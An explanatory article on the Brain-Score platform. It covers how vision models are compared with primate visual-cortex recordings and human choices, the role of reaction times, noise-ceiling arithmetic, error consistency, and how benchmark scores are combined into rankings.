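# Brain-Score and reaction times: judging how human-like a vision model is

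## What Brain-Score compares, and what reaction times add

Brain-Score is a public platform that compares computer models of vision with the brains and behaviour of primates. Researchers upload a model, and the platform tests it on experiments that laboratories have already run on monkeys and people, scores it on each one, and ranks it against other models. Martin Schrimpf began the platform as a doctoral project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues announced it in a September 2018 preprint, *Brain-Score*. It has since grown to dozens of datasets and now also accepts language models, according to the project page, MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*.

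A high rank on Brain-Score means roughly that a vision model's internal activity predicts recordings from the visual system well, and that its pattern of right and wrong answers resembles the human pattern. This is a stricter test than accuracy, since two models can each name 80% of a set of photographs correctly and fail on quite different ones. But people also take longer to answer for some images than for others, in ways their answers don't reveal, and most of the ranked models give an answer without a response time. So even if a model's answers match people's, we can't tell from them whether it uses a similar process.

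### The ventral stream and its models

The recordings come from the ventral stream, a chain of areas that runs from the back of the brain forward along the temporal lobe. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus, then through areas V1, V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Part of the evidence that this chain supports object recognition comes from damage to it. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reviews studies in which lesions near the start of the chain left an animal blind in part of its visual field, while lesions in IT could impair its ability to tell complex objects apart. Not every study found the IT deficit, perhaps because animals can solve some tasks in another way.

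Recognition is hard because the same car produces a different pattern on the retina each time one looks at it, depending on distance, angle, lighting and whatever stands in front of it. DiCarlo and colleagues picture all the response patterns that one object can evoke as a sheet of paper. At the retina, the sheets for different objects are crumpled together in a ball, and each area along the stream smooths them out a little. By IT, they are flat enough for a simple rule to separate them. Comparing a weighted sum of the firing rates of a few hundred neurons with a threshold is enough to tell whether a car is there. The stream puts the information into a form that later parts of the brain can use, without adding any.

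A layered vision model does something comparable in software. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image's pixels and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Each unit in the second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on up to a last layer that gives one number per category of object. Engineers set the weights by training the network on labelled photographs, most often from the large ImageNet collection. Researchers can then compare the early layers with V1, the later ones with IT, and the final output with what a person chooses.

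A feedforward model passes each image once through a series of layers. In the brain, connections also run backwards from later areas to earlier ones and sideways within each area. A recurrent model imitates some of this wiring. Its units feed back on themselves or on earlier layers, so its state changes over several time steps. CORnet-S, which Brain-Score's makers tested in 2018, has only four stages, one for each main area of the stream, and each stage is recurrent.

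Researchers have long disagreed about how much the backward and sideways connections matter for everyday recognition, and DiCarlo and colleagues offer an analogy for each side. In the first, the ventral stream is like a car assembly line, where every worker does a small job and passes the result on. In the second, it is more like an army, where foot soldiers pass up uncertain reports ("maybe I see an edge") and officers, who have the wider view, send back instructions about where to look harder. They took the assembly line as the simplest hypothesis for what they call core recognition, which is naming an object in central vision from a glance of under 200 milliseconds (ms), but granted that cluttered or ambiguous scenes probably need feedback. There was already some reason to doubt the assembly line even for glances. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* describes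 how neurons in IT keep changing their responses while the picture stays still, which a single pass doesn't obviously explain. Seven years after the review, an experiment with DiCarlo among its authors supported recurrence, and much of its evidence concerned timing.

### What the time of a response can tell

Reaction time (RT) is the time between an image appearing and the observer responding. It includes the time taken to see the image, decide on a response and move a finger or an eye.

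The stages differ greatly in length. The first responses in each area of the ventral stream lag those of the previous area by about 10 ms, so a first wave of activity that distinguishes one image from another has spread through much of IT about 100 ms after light reaches the eye. The earliest spikes arrive sooner, and Schrimpf and colleagues began counting at 70 ms when they built their IT benchmark. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) reports that, in people, scalp recordings of the response to the same photograph differ at around 150 ms depending on whether it is a target. Responses made by hand take much longer. DiCarlo and colleagues put the shortest reaction times to single images at about 350 ms in humans and about 250 ms in monkeys. With ambiguous displays, such as a different picture shown to each eye, what the observer sees can take seconds to settle or change.

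Psychologists value reaction times because they can separate stages of processing that look the same, or simply confusing, in a tally of answers. VanRullen describes an experiment in which observers had to respond as fast as possible to the letter P and hold back when they saw a B or an R. On some trials, the P appeared for 26 ms, then a B or R replaced it for another 26 ms. Observers almost always consciously saw only the second letter. Yet their fastest responses, which began at about 290 ms, were the same as when a P appeared alone. This lasted about 25 ms, roughly as long as the P had been shown. The second letter then began to affect the responses, but they did not match what observers had seen until after 415 ms.

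VanRullen concludes that a single feedforward sweep is enough to trigger a fast response, and that awareness needs about another 100 ms of feedback. The first claim is well supported, since a mask that arrives 26 ms late cannot catch up with a signal that keeps moving forward without pause. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the reaction times show that the letter people saw took longer to control their responses, but not which connections were involved in the meantime.

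The experiment by Kar et al. (2019) bears most directly on models. They showed 88 people and two monkeys 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, each for 100 ms, and asked them to pick the object they had seen from a pair. They gave the same task to AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network. The monkeys and the network did about equally well on 149 "control" images, but the monkeys did far better on another 266 "challenge" images. The primates were about equally accurate on the two sets, but people took 25 ms longer on average over the challenge images, and monkeys about 12 ms longer.

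Kar et al. also recorded from electrodes in the IT cortex of both monkeys. For each image, they found the moment at which a simple readout of the IT neurons became as accurate as the monkeys. The median was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. IT neurons began responding to both sets at the same time, to within a fraction of a millisecond, so the delay was not due to signals from the challenge images reaching IT later. A delay of about 28 ms remained when the monkeys merely looked at the images without doing the task. Showing a scrambled picture straight after the image, to cut its processing short, reduced performance more for challenge images than for control images. This difference disappeared once an image had been on the screen for 267 ms.

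Kar et al. interpret these results as evidence that vision needs recurrent circuits even in a single glance. That is probably the most natural reading, though the delay alone shows only that some images need more processing after the first wave. They also found that networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late part of the IT response better than AlexNet and similar eight-layer networks did. Evidently, a network can get some of the extra processing steps from more layers as well as from recurrence.

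A very deep feedforward network that gets the challenge images right would agree with people on both sets, so its behavioural score should go up. But unlike people and monkeys, it would still use the same number of steps on easy and hard images. We would have to compare times as well as answers to detect this difference.

### What the founders of Brain-Score wanted

In their 2018 preprint, Schrimpf and colleagues tested whether networks had become more or less like the brain as they got far better at naming photographs. A few years earlier, researchers had found that networks good at this task also developed internal activity much like that of V4 and IT, although nobody had fitted them to brain data. Schrimpf and colleagues scored dozens of networks on three benchmarks: recordings from V4 in macaque monkeys, recordings from IT in the same animals, and the choices of human observers. Up to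 about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks were also more brain-like, but above that the relation disappeared. The most accurate network in the study, PNASNet, ranked thirteenth on the combined benchmarks, and the shallow recurrent CORnet-S ranked second. The field therefore needed a separate measure of likeness to the brain, because accuracy was no longer a reliable substitute.

This first benchmark largely ignored timing. For each neuron and image, it averaged the firing rate between 70 and 170 ms after the image appeared, the period that carries most of the information about the object's category. The 115 ms and 145 ms times from Kar et al. both fall inside that window, so the average does not show which came first. Schrimpf and colleagues listed the precise dynamics of neural responses among the things they had ignored, and added that these dynamics probably matter for how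 the brain works.

Two years later, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) made the general case in the journal *Neuron*, in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*. They compared vision science to people groping at an elephant, each describing a different part. Each laboratory had its own experiment and often its own small model. None of the results was wrong, but nobody could tell whether a new model was better overall than an old one. To find out, a modeller would have had to decide which measurements mattered, track them down and reproduce each experiment faithfully enough for a fair comparison. Most modellers understandably chose a narrower problem.

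They proposed integrative benchmarking, which means testing every model on the same large and growing collection of experiments. Each benchmark combines a dataset with the steps for repeating the experiment on a model and a fixed way of comparing the model's results with the animal's or person's. Models must follow three "rules of the road". A model must take in images or films, as the eye does, rather than numbers that describe them. Its parts must approximate networks of neurons, and the modeller must specify which part corresponds to which brain area. It must also be able to attempt the tasks that experimenters set their subjects. Researchers can then test the model much like a laboratory animal, by showing it a picture, recording activity in the part assigned to brain area V4, and collecting its response to a task about the picture.

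The founders most valued models that "score well on all of the available benchmarks". A model that predicts V4 superbly and human choices badly accounts for only part of vision. They did not require a model to be simple or even understandable, noting that Kepler's laws described the motion of the planets more than 80 years before Newton explained it. They thought an accurate model would be useful before anyone had a theory of why it worked, for instance in choosing patterns of electrical stimulation that might give blind people some sight. They also expected the collection to grow a great deal from the six benchmarks it had at the time, which they called "way too few", and another 23 were on the way.

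The founders hoped that a public ranking would do for models of the brain what the ImageNet competition had done for computer vision, and Brain-Score went on to hold contests of its own. The first, in 2022, was for models. Purdue Engineering's *Join the 2022 Brain-Score Competition* lists over 30 benchmarks and $6,000 in prizes across three tracks: the overall score, V1, and object recognition behaviour. Announcing the second contest, Brain-Score (2024) said that the 2022 entries had predicted the existing benchmarks reasonably well, and offered a $10,000 prize pool for new benchmarks on which the leading models failed. It had one track for neural data and one for behaviour, and the prize in each went to the experiment with the lowest average score across all models.

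Entrants could look for anything the models were missing, but an entry in the behavioural track had to use a task that the models could perform. The examples in the announcement were naming an image, giving a probability for each category and picking the odd one out. These tasks measure what a model chooses or how likely each choice is, but not how long the model takes to respond.

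## How a neural score is computed

The IT benchmark from the 2018 preprint is still on the platform as MajajHong2015, and it works much like other neural benchmarks. The benchmark uses the activity of one layer of a model to predict how strongly each recording site in a monkey's IT cortex responded to a picture. The neural score measures how well the predictions match the recordings, adjusted for noise in the recordings.

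### The recordings

Majaj and colleagues, who published the data in 2015, made 2,560 greyscale pictures by pasting three-dimensional models of objects onto natural backgrounds. The objects came from eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables), with eight objects in each. The researchers varied position, size and pose at random to make the objects hard for both monkeys and machines to recognise.

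Two macaques watched the pictures without doing any task. Each picture appeared for 100 ms, followed by a 100 ms gap. The pictures were shown in shuffled order, about 50 times each. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 88 in V4. Schrimpf and colleagues expressed each site's average firing rate in the 70–170 ms window relative to its response to a blank grey image. For IT, this gives a table with a row for each of the 2,560 pictures and a column for each of the 168 sites.

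### From a layer to a prediction

The platform shows the same pictures to the model and records the activations of one layer. This gives a second table with the same rows and a column for every unit. A layer can have many thousands of units, so Schrimpf and colleagues first compress it. They show the model 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and use principal components analysis to find the 1,000 weighted sums of units that capture most of the variation in its responses. Each benchmark picture then has 1,000 numbers instead of one for every unit. Because the compression is based on a separate set of photographs, it stays the same however they later divide the benchmark pictures.

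A regression then relates the two tables. For each site, it assumes that

y = Xw + ε

where y is the site's response to each picture, X is the table of compressed activations, w is a list of weights and ε is noise. The computer sets the weights using nine tenths of the pictures, or 2,304 of them, and then predicts the responses to the other 256. Testing on new pictures is essential. With so many weights to adjust, a regression can fit much of the noise in the pictures it learns from, and this is no help with pictures it has not seen.

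Schrimpf and colleagues found ordinary regression slow and not robust enough, so they use partial least squares (PLS) regression with 25 components. PLS finds the weighted sum of the activations that covaries most strongly with the neural responses, then the strongest such sum in what remains, and repeats this until it has 25. It predicts the responses from those 25 sums alone, which leaves much less room for fitting noise than 1,000 free weights would.

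The next step is to compare the predictions with the recordings at each site, using the Pearson correlation across the held-out pictures:

r = Σ(y − ȳ)(y′ − ȳ′) / √[Σ(y − ȳ)² × Σ(y′ − ȳ′)²]

Here y is the recorded response to a picture, y′ is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages over pictures. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the recordings, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged, so a model can score well by predicting which pictures excite a site more than others, without matching the actual firing rates.

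The platform takes the median of the 168 correlations, because such values are rarely normally distributed. It repeats the procedure for ten different divisions of the pictures, averages the ten medians, and divides by the noise ceiling, which is about 0.82 for this benchmark. If rᵢₖ is the correlation at site i in division k, then

normalised score = [(1/10) × Σₖ medianᵢ(rᵢₖ)] / 0.82

If the ten medians average 0.55, the normalised score is 0.55 / 0.82 = 0.67. The layer then predicts a typical IT site about two thirds as well as is possible given the noise.

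The score of 0.67 doesn't show how much the sites vary. It could come from 168 sites with correlations all near 0.55, or from a mixture of sites at 0.8 and sites near zero. It also may not be the ratio for any particular site, since the site with the middle correlation need not have a ceiling of 0.82. Some researchers avoid this mismatch by dividing each site's correlation by its own ceiling before averaging.

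### Choosing the layer

Someone has to choose which layer of a network stands for IT, and a 50-layer network has 50 candidates. Brain-Score's model submission template, now archived, distinguishes two kinds of submission. A "brain model" already produces firing rates for named brain areas, so its maker has decided which part stands for IT. A "base model" is an ordinary machine-learning network whose parts have not been matched to brain areas, and the platform assigns its layers by a standard procedure. According to the template, most entrants who are unsure should submit a base model.

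Brain-Score's *Developer Clarifications* describes the standard procedure. The platform scores the model's layers on the public version of a benchmark to choose which layer represents each brain area. It then scores the model on private data that weren't used to make that choice. This guards against luck, because when many layers are tried, one may do well on a particular set of pictures by chance. Anyone can run the public benchmarks on their own computer, but a public score lacks this protection if the same data were used to choose the layer. The resulting bias is probably small with thousands of pictures, since a layer could score highest by luck only if it was nearly as good as the best one.

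A good IT score shows that a regression can predict IT well from one of the network's layers. The earlier layers may not resemble the areas before IT, and because a layer is chosen separately for each area, the one for V4 might not come before the one for IT. Readers can often check the order. If a model has a standard map of areas to layers, the scoring function in Brain-Score's *Source code for brainscore_vision* attaches that map to each score.

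### The noise ceiling

A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. Averaging over 50 showings removes most of this noise, but no model can predict what is left. Pospisil and Bair (2021) point out in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* that even a model that perfectly explains how a neuron responds to different images can therefore appear to do badly. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score such a model would get.

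Let S be the signal variance, meaning how much a site's true response varies from picture to picture. Let N be the variance of the noise on a single showing. Averaging over n showings divides the noise variance by n, so the averaged responses have a variance of S + N/n. A perfect model would predict the signal exactly, and its correlation with the averaged responses would be

ceiling = √[S / (S + N/n)]

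With S = 1 and N = 4, the ceiling is √(1/5) = 0.45 for one repetition, √(1/1.4) = 0.85 for ten, and √(1/1.1) = 0.95 for forty.

The ceiling depends on how many times the experimenters repeat each stimulus, as well as on the brain. If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.70 with the true signal, their correlation with the recordings would be 0.59 after ten repetitions and 0.67 after forty, even though the model is the same. Dividing by the ceiling gives 0.70 in both cases, which is why researchers normalise scores before comparing datasets.

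Nobody can observe the signal without the noise, so researchers estimate the ceiling from the repetitions. Schrimpf and colleagues split the repetitions in half, average each half, and correlate the two averages across pictures. With S = 1, N = 4 and ten repetitions, each half contains five showings, and the correlation between the halves would be 1/(1 + 4/5) = 0.56. This underestimates the reliability of the full data, which has twice as many showings. The Spearman-Brown correction adjusts for this by turning a correlation ρ between halves into 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which here is 0.71, the correlation expected between two separate sets of ten showings.

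### Correlation or explained variance?

That 0.71 is S / (S + N/n), without the square root. It is the correlation between two noisy sets of recordings. A perfect model would have a higher correlation with the recordings, the square root of 0.71, or 0.85, because only the recordings would be noisy.

The ceiling is 0.85 for a correlation and 0.71 for explained variance (R²), which is the share of the variation in the responses that the predictions account for. Dividing a correlation by 0.71 inflates the result, and a perfect model would score about 1.2 out of a possible 1. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart pointed out this mistake in December 2025. To avoid it, the checklist in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for taking the square root if the score is a correlation but not if it is R².

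Brain-Score's original method appears to break this rule. Schrimpf and colleagues score each site by a correlation, but the ceiling they describe is the corrected correlation between halves, with no square root. (When they normalise scores for human choices, they do take one.)

The general correction for noise divides by √(a × b), where a is the reliability of the predictions and b the reliability of the recordings. This simplifies to b, with no square root, only if the two are equally reliable. The predictions are probably much more reliable than the recordings, so the square root should stay. They do pick up some noise, because the computer sets their weights from noisy responses, but each weight draws on more than 2,000 pictures.

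Live scores involve a further step, as a trial run on the public MajajHong2015 IT benchmark shows. The introductory file for Brain-Score's vision code lists the run's raw correlation as 0.2255, its ceiling as 0.8158 and its final score as 0.0764. Dividing the raw correlation by the ceiling gives 0.276, and squaring that gives the final score. So this benchmark reports the square of the normalised correlation, as a measure of explained variance. The model with a normalised correlation of 0.67 would appear on the platform with a score of 0.45. The abstract of a talk about the platform, listed on World Wide's *Topic* page, also uses explained variance, and puts the match between models and brain data at about 50%.

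Benchmarks may follow different conventions. Brain-Score's *Source code for brainscore_vision.benchmarks* contains a general function that divides a score by its ceiling without squaring. The platform's output includes the raw value and the ceiling along with the score, so the safest way to find out which scale a score is on is to repeat the arithmetic above.

The same raw correlation of 0.55 can therefore give four different results. The last two rows assume that the ceiling of 0.82 is a corrected correlation between halves, as in the 2018 description.

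| What is reported | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation divided by 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The same, squared, as in the trial run | (0.55 / 0.82)² | 0.45 |
| Correlation divided by the square root of 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Explained variance divided by 0.82 | 0.55² / 0.82 | 0.37 |

On a single benchmark, all four conventions rank models in the same order. The choice of convention matters when someone uses the score to judge how much a model still has to improve, compares it with a score from another paper, or averages it with other scores, as the platform does. If the assumption about the ceiling is right, the platform's 0.45 overstates the share of explainable variance, which is closer to 0.37.

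### How accurate are the ceilings?

Maier and colleagues, including Schrimpf, studied five common ways of estimating a ceiling. They used a mathematical model of a brain recording to work out when each method goes wrong. They then checked the results against simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling, and against three sets of real recordings. In the first set, people in a brain scanner (fMRI) saw 100 images 12 times each. In the second, people with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) saw 200 images 80 times each. In the third, 16 people in a scanner each watched a 48-minute episode of *Sherlock* once.

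Two of the methods suit responses averaged over repetitions, as in MajajHong2015. One is the split-half method, with the square root included. The other estimates the noise variance N from how much responses to the same picture vary between showings, then subtracts N/n from the variance of the averaged responses to get the signal variance S, where n is the number of showings averaged. Both are accurate if every showing evokes the same underlying signal, apart from some errors when there are few pictures and the signal is weak.

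But the signal itself may change from one showing to the next. A picture may evoke a different response once it has become familiar, for instance, or the electrodes may sit slightly differently in a later session. Both methods then mistake some of the signal for noise, and the estimated ceiling is too low. If V is the variance of the signal between showings and S is now the variance of the average signal, the variance method gives

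√[(S − V/(n − 1)) / (S + N/n)]

The true ceiling is the same expression without V. Suppose S = 1 and N = 4 again, and V = 1, which is a large change. With five showings, the estimate is 0.65 and the true ceiling is 0.75. More showings nearly close the gap, and with fifty the estimate is 0.95 and the true ceiling is 0.96.

The *Sherlock* recordings are harder to use because the only repeat recordings come from other people. Brains differ in their anatomy and organisation, so averaging across people can cancel out real signals. For this reason, researchers often predict each person's recording separately. A common estimate of the ceiling is the correlation between one person's recording and the average of everyone else's. This is always too low for a small group, because the average is still noisy. Some researchers include that person in the average. Each recording then correlates partly with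 itself, which usually makes the estimate too high if all the brains carry the same signal. If the brains differ, both estimates settle below the true ceiling as the group grows. In simulations that mimicked the *Sherlock* data, including the person gave too low an estimate with about eight or more viewers, so this method cannot provide an upper limit.

The fifth method, which Schrimpf and others introduced in 2021 for language models, uses regression to predict one person's recordings from the other people's, then extrapolates to an infinitely large group. This could in principle find the true ceiling even when brains differ, since a regression can recombine other people's signals to match the person being predicted. But each added person brings more predictors, and recordings are usually too short to fit them all well. The extrapolation also assumes that the estimate levels off quickly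 as people are added. Both problems lower the estimate, and Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why studies using the method so often report models that score above the ceiling.

Underestimating the ceiling inflates the normalised score, because the raw correlation is divided by the ceiling. If a model has a raw correlation of 0.60 and the true ceiling is 0.85, its normalised score should be 0.71. With an estimated ceiling of 0.75, the score would be 0.80, and the model would appear closer to the ceiling than it is. The ceiling can also be overestimated when noise shared by several repetitions, such as a slow drift in the equipment, is counted as signal.

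For averaged responses, Maier and colleagues recommend the variance method. If researchers can establish only a lower limit for the ceiling, they should report the score as a range, from the raw score to the raw score divided by that limit, capped at 1. In the example, the range would be 0.60 to 0.80.

The choice of estimator probably makes little difference to MajajHong2015. Its repetitions came from the same animals, and with about 50 repetitions, even a large change in the signal would have a small effect. This is an extrapolation, since the tests did not include recordings from electrodes inside the brain. The missing square root looks like a bigger problem, since adding it would raise the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.91.

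Maier and colleagues also raise the question of which signals the ceiling should include, which better statistics cannot settle. Their ceiling includes everything that is reproducible in a given brain, even its individual quirks. This is the right standard for predicting the recordings from two particular monkeys. A ceiling for judging whether a model is brain-like in general should arguably include only the signals that most individuals share, and the true ceiling would then be lower.

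### Regression and representational similarity

Predicting responses is one of two common ways to compare a model with a brain area. The other, as *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes, is to measure how similar their representational geometry is, meaning which images each of them treats as alike. The usual method is representational similarity analysis (RSA). As Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari (2026) explain in *BBScore*, a lecture on a separate benchmarking platform, RSA makes a table of how differently the model responds to each pair of images, makes the same table for the brain, and correlates the two. For the 2,560 pictures in MajajHong2015, each table would cover about 3.3 million pairs. Standard RSA fits no weights, so strong activity in the layer affects the score even if it is unrelated to IT, whereas regression can give that activity a low weight. A layer that contained all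 of IT's information and much else could therefore score well on regression and badly on RSA. Some researchers combine the two methods. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, for example, reweights a model's features before comparing its table with one from human IT. Because a regression score of 0.6 and an RSA score of 0.6 mean different things, a claim that a model "matches IT" is hard to judge without knowing which method produced it.

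## How choices are scored and how the ranking is made

Brain-Score defines a model's behaviour as the objects it picks when naming what each image shows. The behavioural score measures how closely those choices match people's, including their mistakes.

### Which images people find hard

Brain-Score's documentation, *Benchmarks*, gives "Rajalingham2018-i2n" as an example of a benchmark. Its measure comes from Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*. They placed 24 objects, such as a zebra, a wrench and a tank, on unrelated backgrounds at random positions, sizes and angles, and made 100 images of each.

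On each trial, a person saw one image for 100 ms, then pictures of two objects, and clicked on the object they had just seen. With 24 objects, there are 276 possible pairs. The researchers shuffled the pairs from trial to trial so nobody could prepare for a particular pair, such as zebra and dog. They recruited 1,472 people through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected 927,296 trials, which they pooled as if one person had done them all. Most of the analysis uses 240 of the images, ten per object, each with about 1,400 trials. People had up to a second to click, but the measure uses only which object they chose.

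A network trained on ImageNet has no output for "zebra or dog?", so it needs a decoder. Rajalingham and colleagues took the activations of the network's second-to-last layer and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to turn them into 24 probabilities, one per object. They tested the classifier only on images not used to train it. For a given pair of objects, they took the two probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the classifier gives 0.30 to zebra and 0.10 to dog, the model counts as choosing the zebra on 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% of trials. The model's choices therefore depend partly on the decoder. The researchers note that reading them from another layer would amount to testing a new model.

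The next step is to calculate how well the observer, whether human or network, tells each image from each alternative:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

For one zebra image paired with a dog, the hit rate is the share of trials on which the observer correctly chooses the zebra. The false alarm rate is the share of dog images for which the observer chooses the zebra. Z converts each rate to a position on a normal curve, and d′ is the difference between the two positions. With a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. Subtracting the false alarm term removes any bias towards one answer, so an observer who chose the zebra 90% of the time whatever the image showed would have a d′ of 0.

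Each of the 240 images has 23 possible alternatives, which gives 5,520 values of d′ for people and 5,520 for the model. Some of the variation comes from the objects themselves, since camels are easy to confuse with dogs in almost any picture. To remove it, the researchers take each value and subtract the average for all images of the same object with the same alternative. If zebra images average 2.50 against dogs, the image above gets 2.12 − 2.50 = −0.38, so it is harder to tell from a dog than the average zebra image. The "n" in the benchmark's name stands for this normalisation.

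Finally, they correlate the model's 5,520 values with the human ones and correct for noise:

consistency = r(model, human) / √[r(model, model) × r(human, human)]

The two terms under the root are reliabilities, which the researchers estimate by the split-half method. With a raw correlation of 0.40, a human reliability of 0.64 and a model reliability of 1, the consistency is 0.40 / √(0.64 × 1) = 0.50. Squaring the consistency gives the share of explainable variation that the model accounts for, which is 25% in this example.

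How well the networks matched people depended heavily on the normalisation. When the researchers compared only which pairs of objects were hard to tell apart, all six ImageNet-trained networks agreed with people about as well as monkeys did. On the normalised image-by-image measure, the best network, Inception-v3, scored 0.53, compared with 0.75 for a pool of five monkeys and 0.77 for a separate pool of five people. Inception-v3 thus accounted for only about 28% of the explainable variation in which images people found hard.

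Rajalingham and colleagues tried to improve Inception-v3's agreement with people. They gave it images that were sharp in the centre and blurred towards the edge, as on the retina, changed its decoder, and trained it on millions of synthetic images like those in the test. None of these changes improved agreement significantly. Averaging over several copies of the network, trained from different starting points, did not close the gap either. These networks are old now, but the experiment still shows why the unit of comparison matters, since a model may confuse the same objects as people do without matching their errors on individual images.

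### Error consistency

Error consistency measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. It is a simpler measure that doesn't require d′ or a pool of a thousand people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Geirhos and colleagues used it in 2021 for a set of tests called model-vs-human, which Brain-Score later adopted.

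Suppose a person and a model each name 80 of 100 images correctly, with this overlap:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 images. That sounds impressive, but two observers with 80% accuracy and nothing else in common would both be right on 64 images (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), and so agree on 68. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be, a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

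κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A κ of 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together, and 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain the values in between in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the same agreement. In the example, the model behaves as if it had copied half of the person's results.

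The measure doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and the model mistakes it for a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. Rajalingham and colleagues' measure would capture some of that difference, since it keeps a separate value for each alternative.

Unequal accuracy makes κ harder to interpret. Suppose a person gets 75 images out of 100 right and a model gets 95. Even if the model fails only on images that the person also fails on, they disagree on 20. The observed agreement is then 0.80, the expected agreement is 0.725, and κ cannot exceed 0.27. If the model is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the person does. A low value can therefore mean that a model processes images differently from people, or just that it is better at the task. Klein and colleagues recommend images on which people are right about half the time, because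 κ can then still be read as the share of copied responses even when the model's accuracy differs.

The images in model-vs-human are deliberately hard and come from 16 everyday categories. Most are distorted, for example by added noise or inverted colours, and others are sketches or silhouettes. People saw each image for 200 ms, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short any recurrent processing. There are 17 experiments, usually with four to six observers each. To score a model, Geirhos and colleagues average its κ over the observers at each level of distortion, then over the levels, then over the experiments. Brain-Score also divides each κ by the κ between one person and another under the same conditions, as Klein and colleagues describe. If the κ between people is 0.40, a model whose κ with them is 0.30 scores 0.75.

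The best raw values for error consistency are getting closer to the human one. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) puts the average between people at 0.43. The previous record, 0.31, belonged to Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier. Those researchers suspected that learning to generate images had made it more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They blurred the test images before showing them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an ordinary classifier trained to match images with captions, and its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37.

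The amount of blur that worked best roughly matches the detail that the human eye and early visual system pass on in 200 ms, so the gain may well reflect a real property of human vision. But the blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, exactly the human average, and a closer match in accuracy makes a higher κ possible. A filter fitted to the data did slightly better, at 0.38, but the researchers tested it on the same images they had used to fit it.

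These figures can't be compared with those on Brain-Score. The platform assumes that every input fills eight degrees of the visual field, so it surrounds the model-vs-human images with grey. The picture then takes up fewer of the model's pixels and loses detail. Wolff and colleagues point out that this is why error consistency on Brain-Score doesn't match the original tests. A little blur changed OpenCLIP's results a lot, so the difference could be large for some models.

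The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, a 95% confidence interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and they recommend at least 1,000. They then resampled the 2021 data 10,000 times and ranked its 52 models each time. On average, about 94% of pairs of models kept their order, and people were always more consistent with each other than models were with them. But every model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a vision transformer trained with CLIP, the method that OpenCLIP copies, came first on error consistency, and any of the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues had to estimate the confidence intervals for Brain-Score because the platform doesn't store models' individual responses.

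### From many scores to one rank

Brain-Score divides each benchmark's score by that benchmark's noise ceiling, using the steps described earlier for neural data. According to Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, the platform sorts benchmarks into neural, behavioural and engineering sets. The neural set has subsets for V1, V2, V4 and IT. The engineering set, which includes ImageNet accuracy, doesn't count towards the ranking. A model's overall score is the plain average of its neural and behavioural scores.

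Grouping affects how much each experiment counts. If the neural score is a plain average of the four areas, each area contributes an eighth of the overall score. Each of ten IT benchmarks would then contribute an eightieth, while a single V2 benchmark would contribute an eighth. The V2 experiment would count ten times as much as each IT experiment, even if nobody had judged it more important.

The neural and behavioural halves have equal weight in the average, but the behavioural half had much more influence on the ranking in 2024. Ahlert and colleagues found that behavioural scores explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, and neural scores 33.33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because models with good behavioural scores tended to have somewhat better neural scores too. The two models ranked highest overall were only 71st and 75th by neural score.

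This happens because behavioural scores varied more across models than neural scores did, so they had more effect on the order of the averages. If every model had a neural score of 0.45, the neural half would add 0.225 to every total and leave the order unchanged. If the two percentages are squared correlations across the same models, the standard deviation of the behavioural scores was √[(1 − 0.3333) / (1 − 0.9525)], or about 3.7, times that of the neural scores.

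Ahlert and colleagues compare the plain average with two alternatives. One is to convert scores to z-scores before averaging, by subtracting the average over all models and dividing by the standard deviation, so that each measure has the same spread. The other is to rank the models on each measure and average the ranks. Three invented models show how the choice can change the winner:

| Model | Neural | Behavioural | Plain average | Average z-score | Average rank |
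|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.420 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.365 | −0.42 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.450 | −0.07 | 2.0 |

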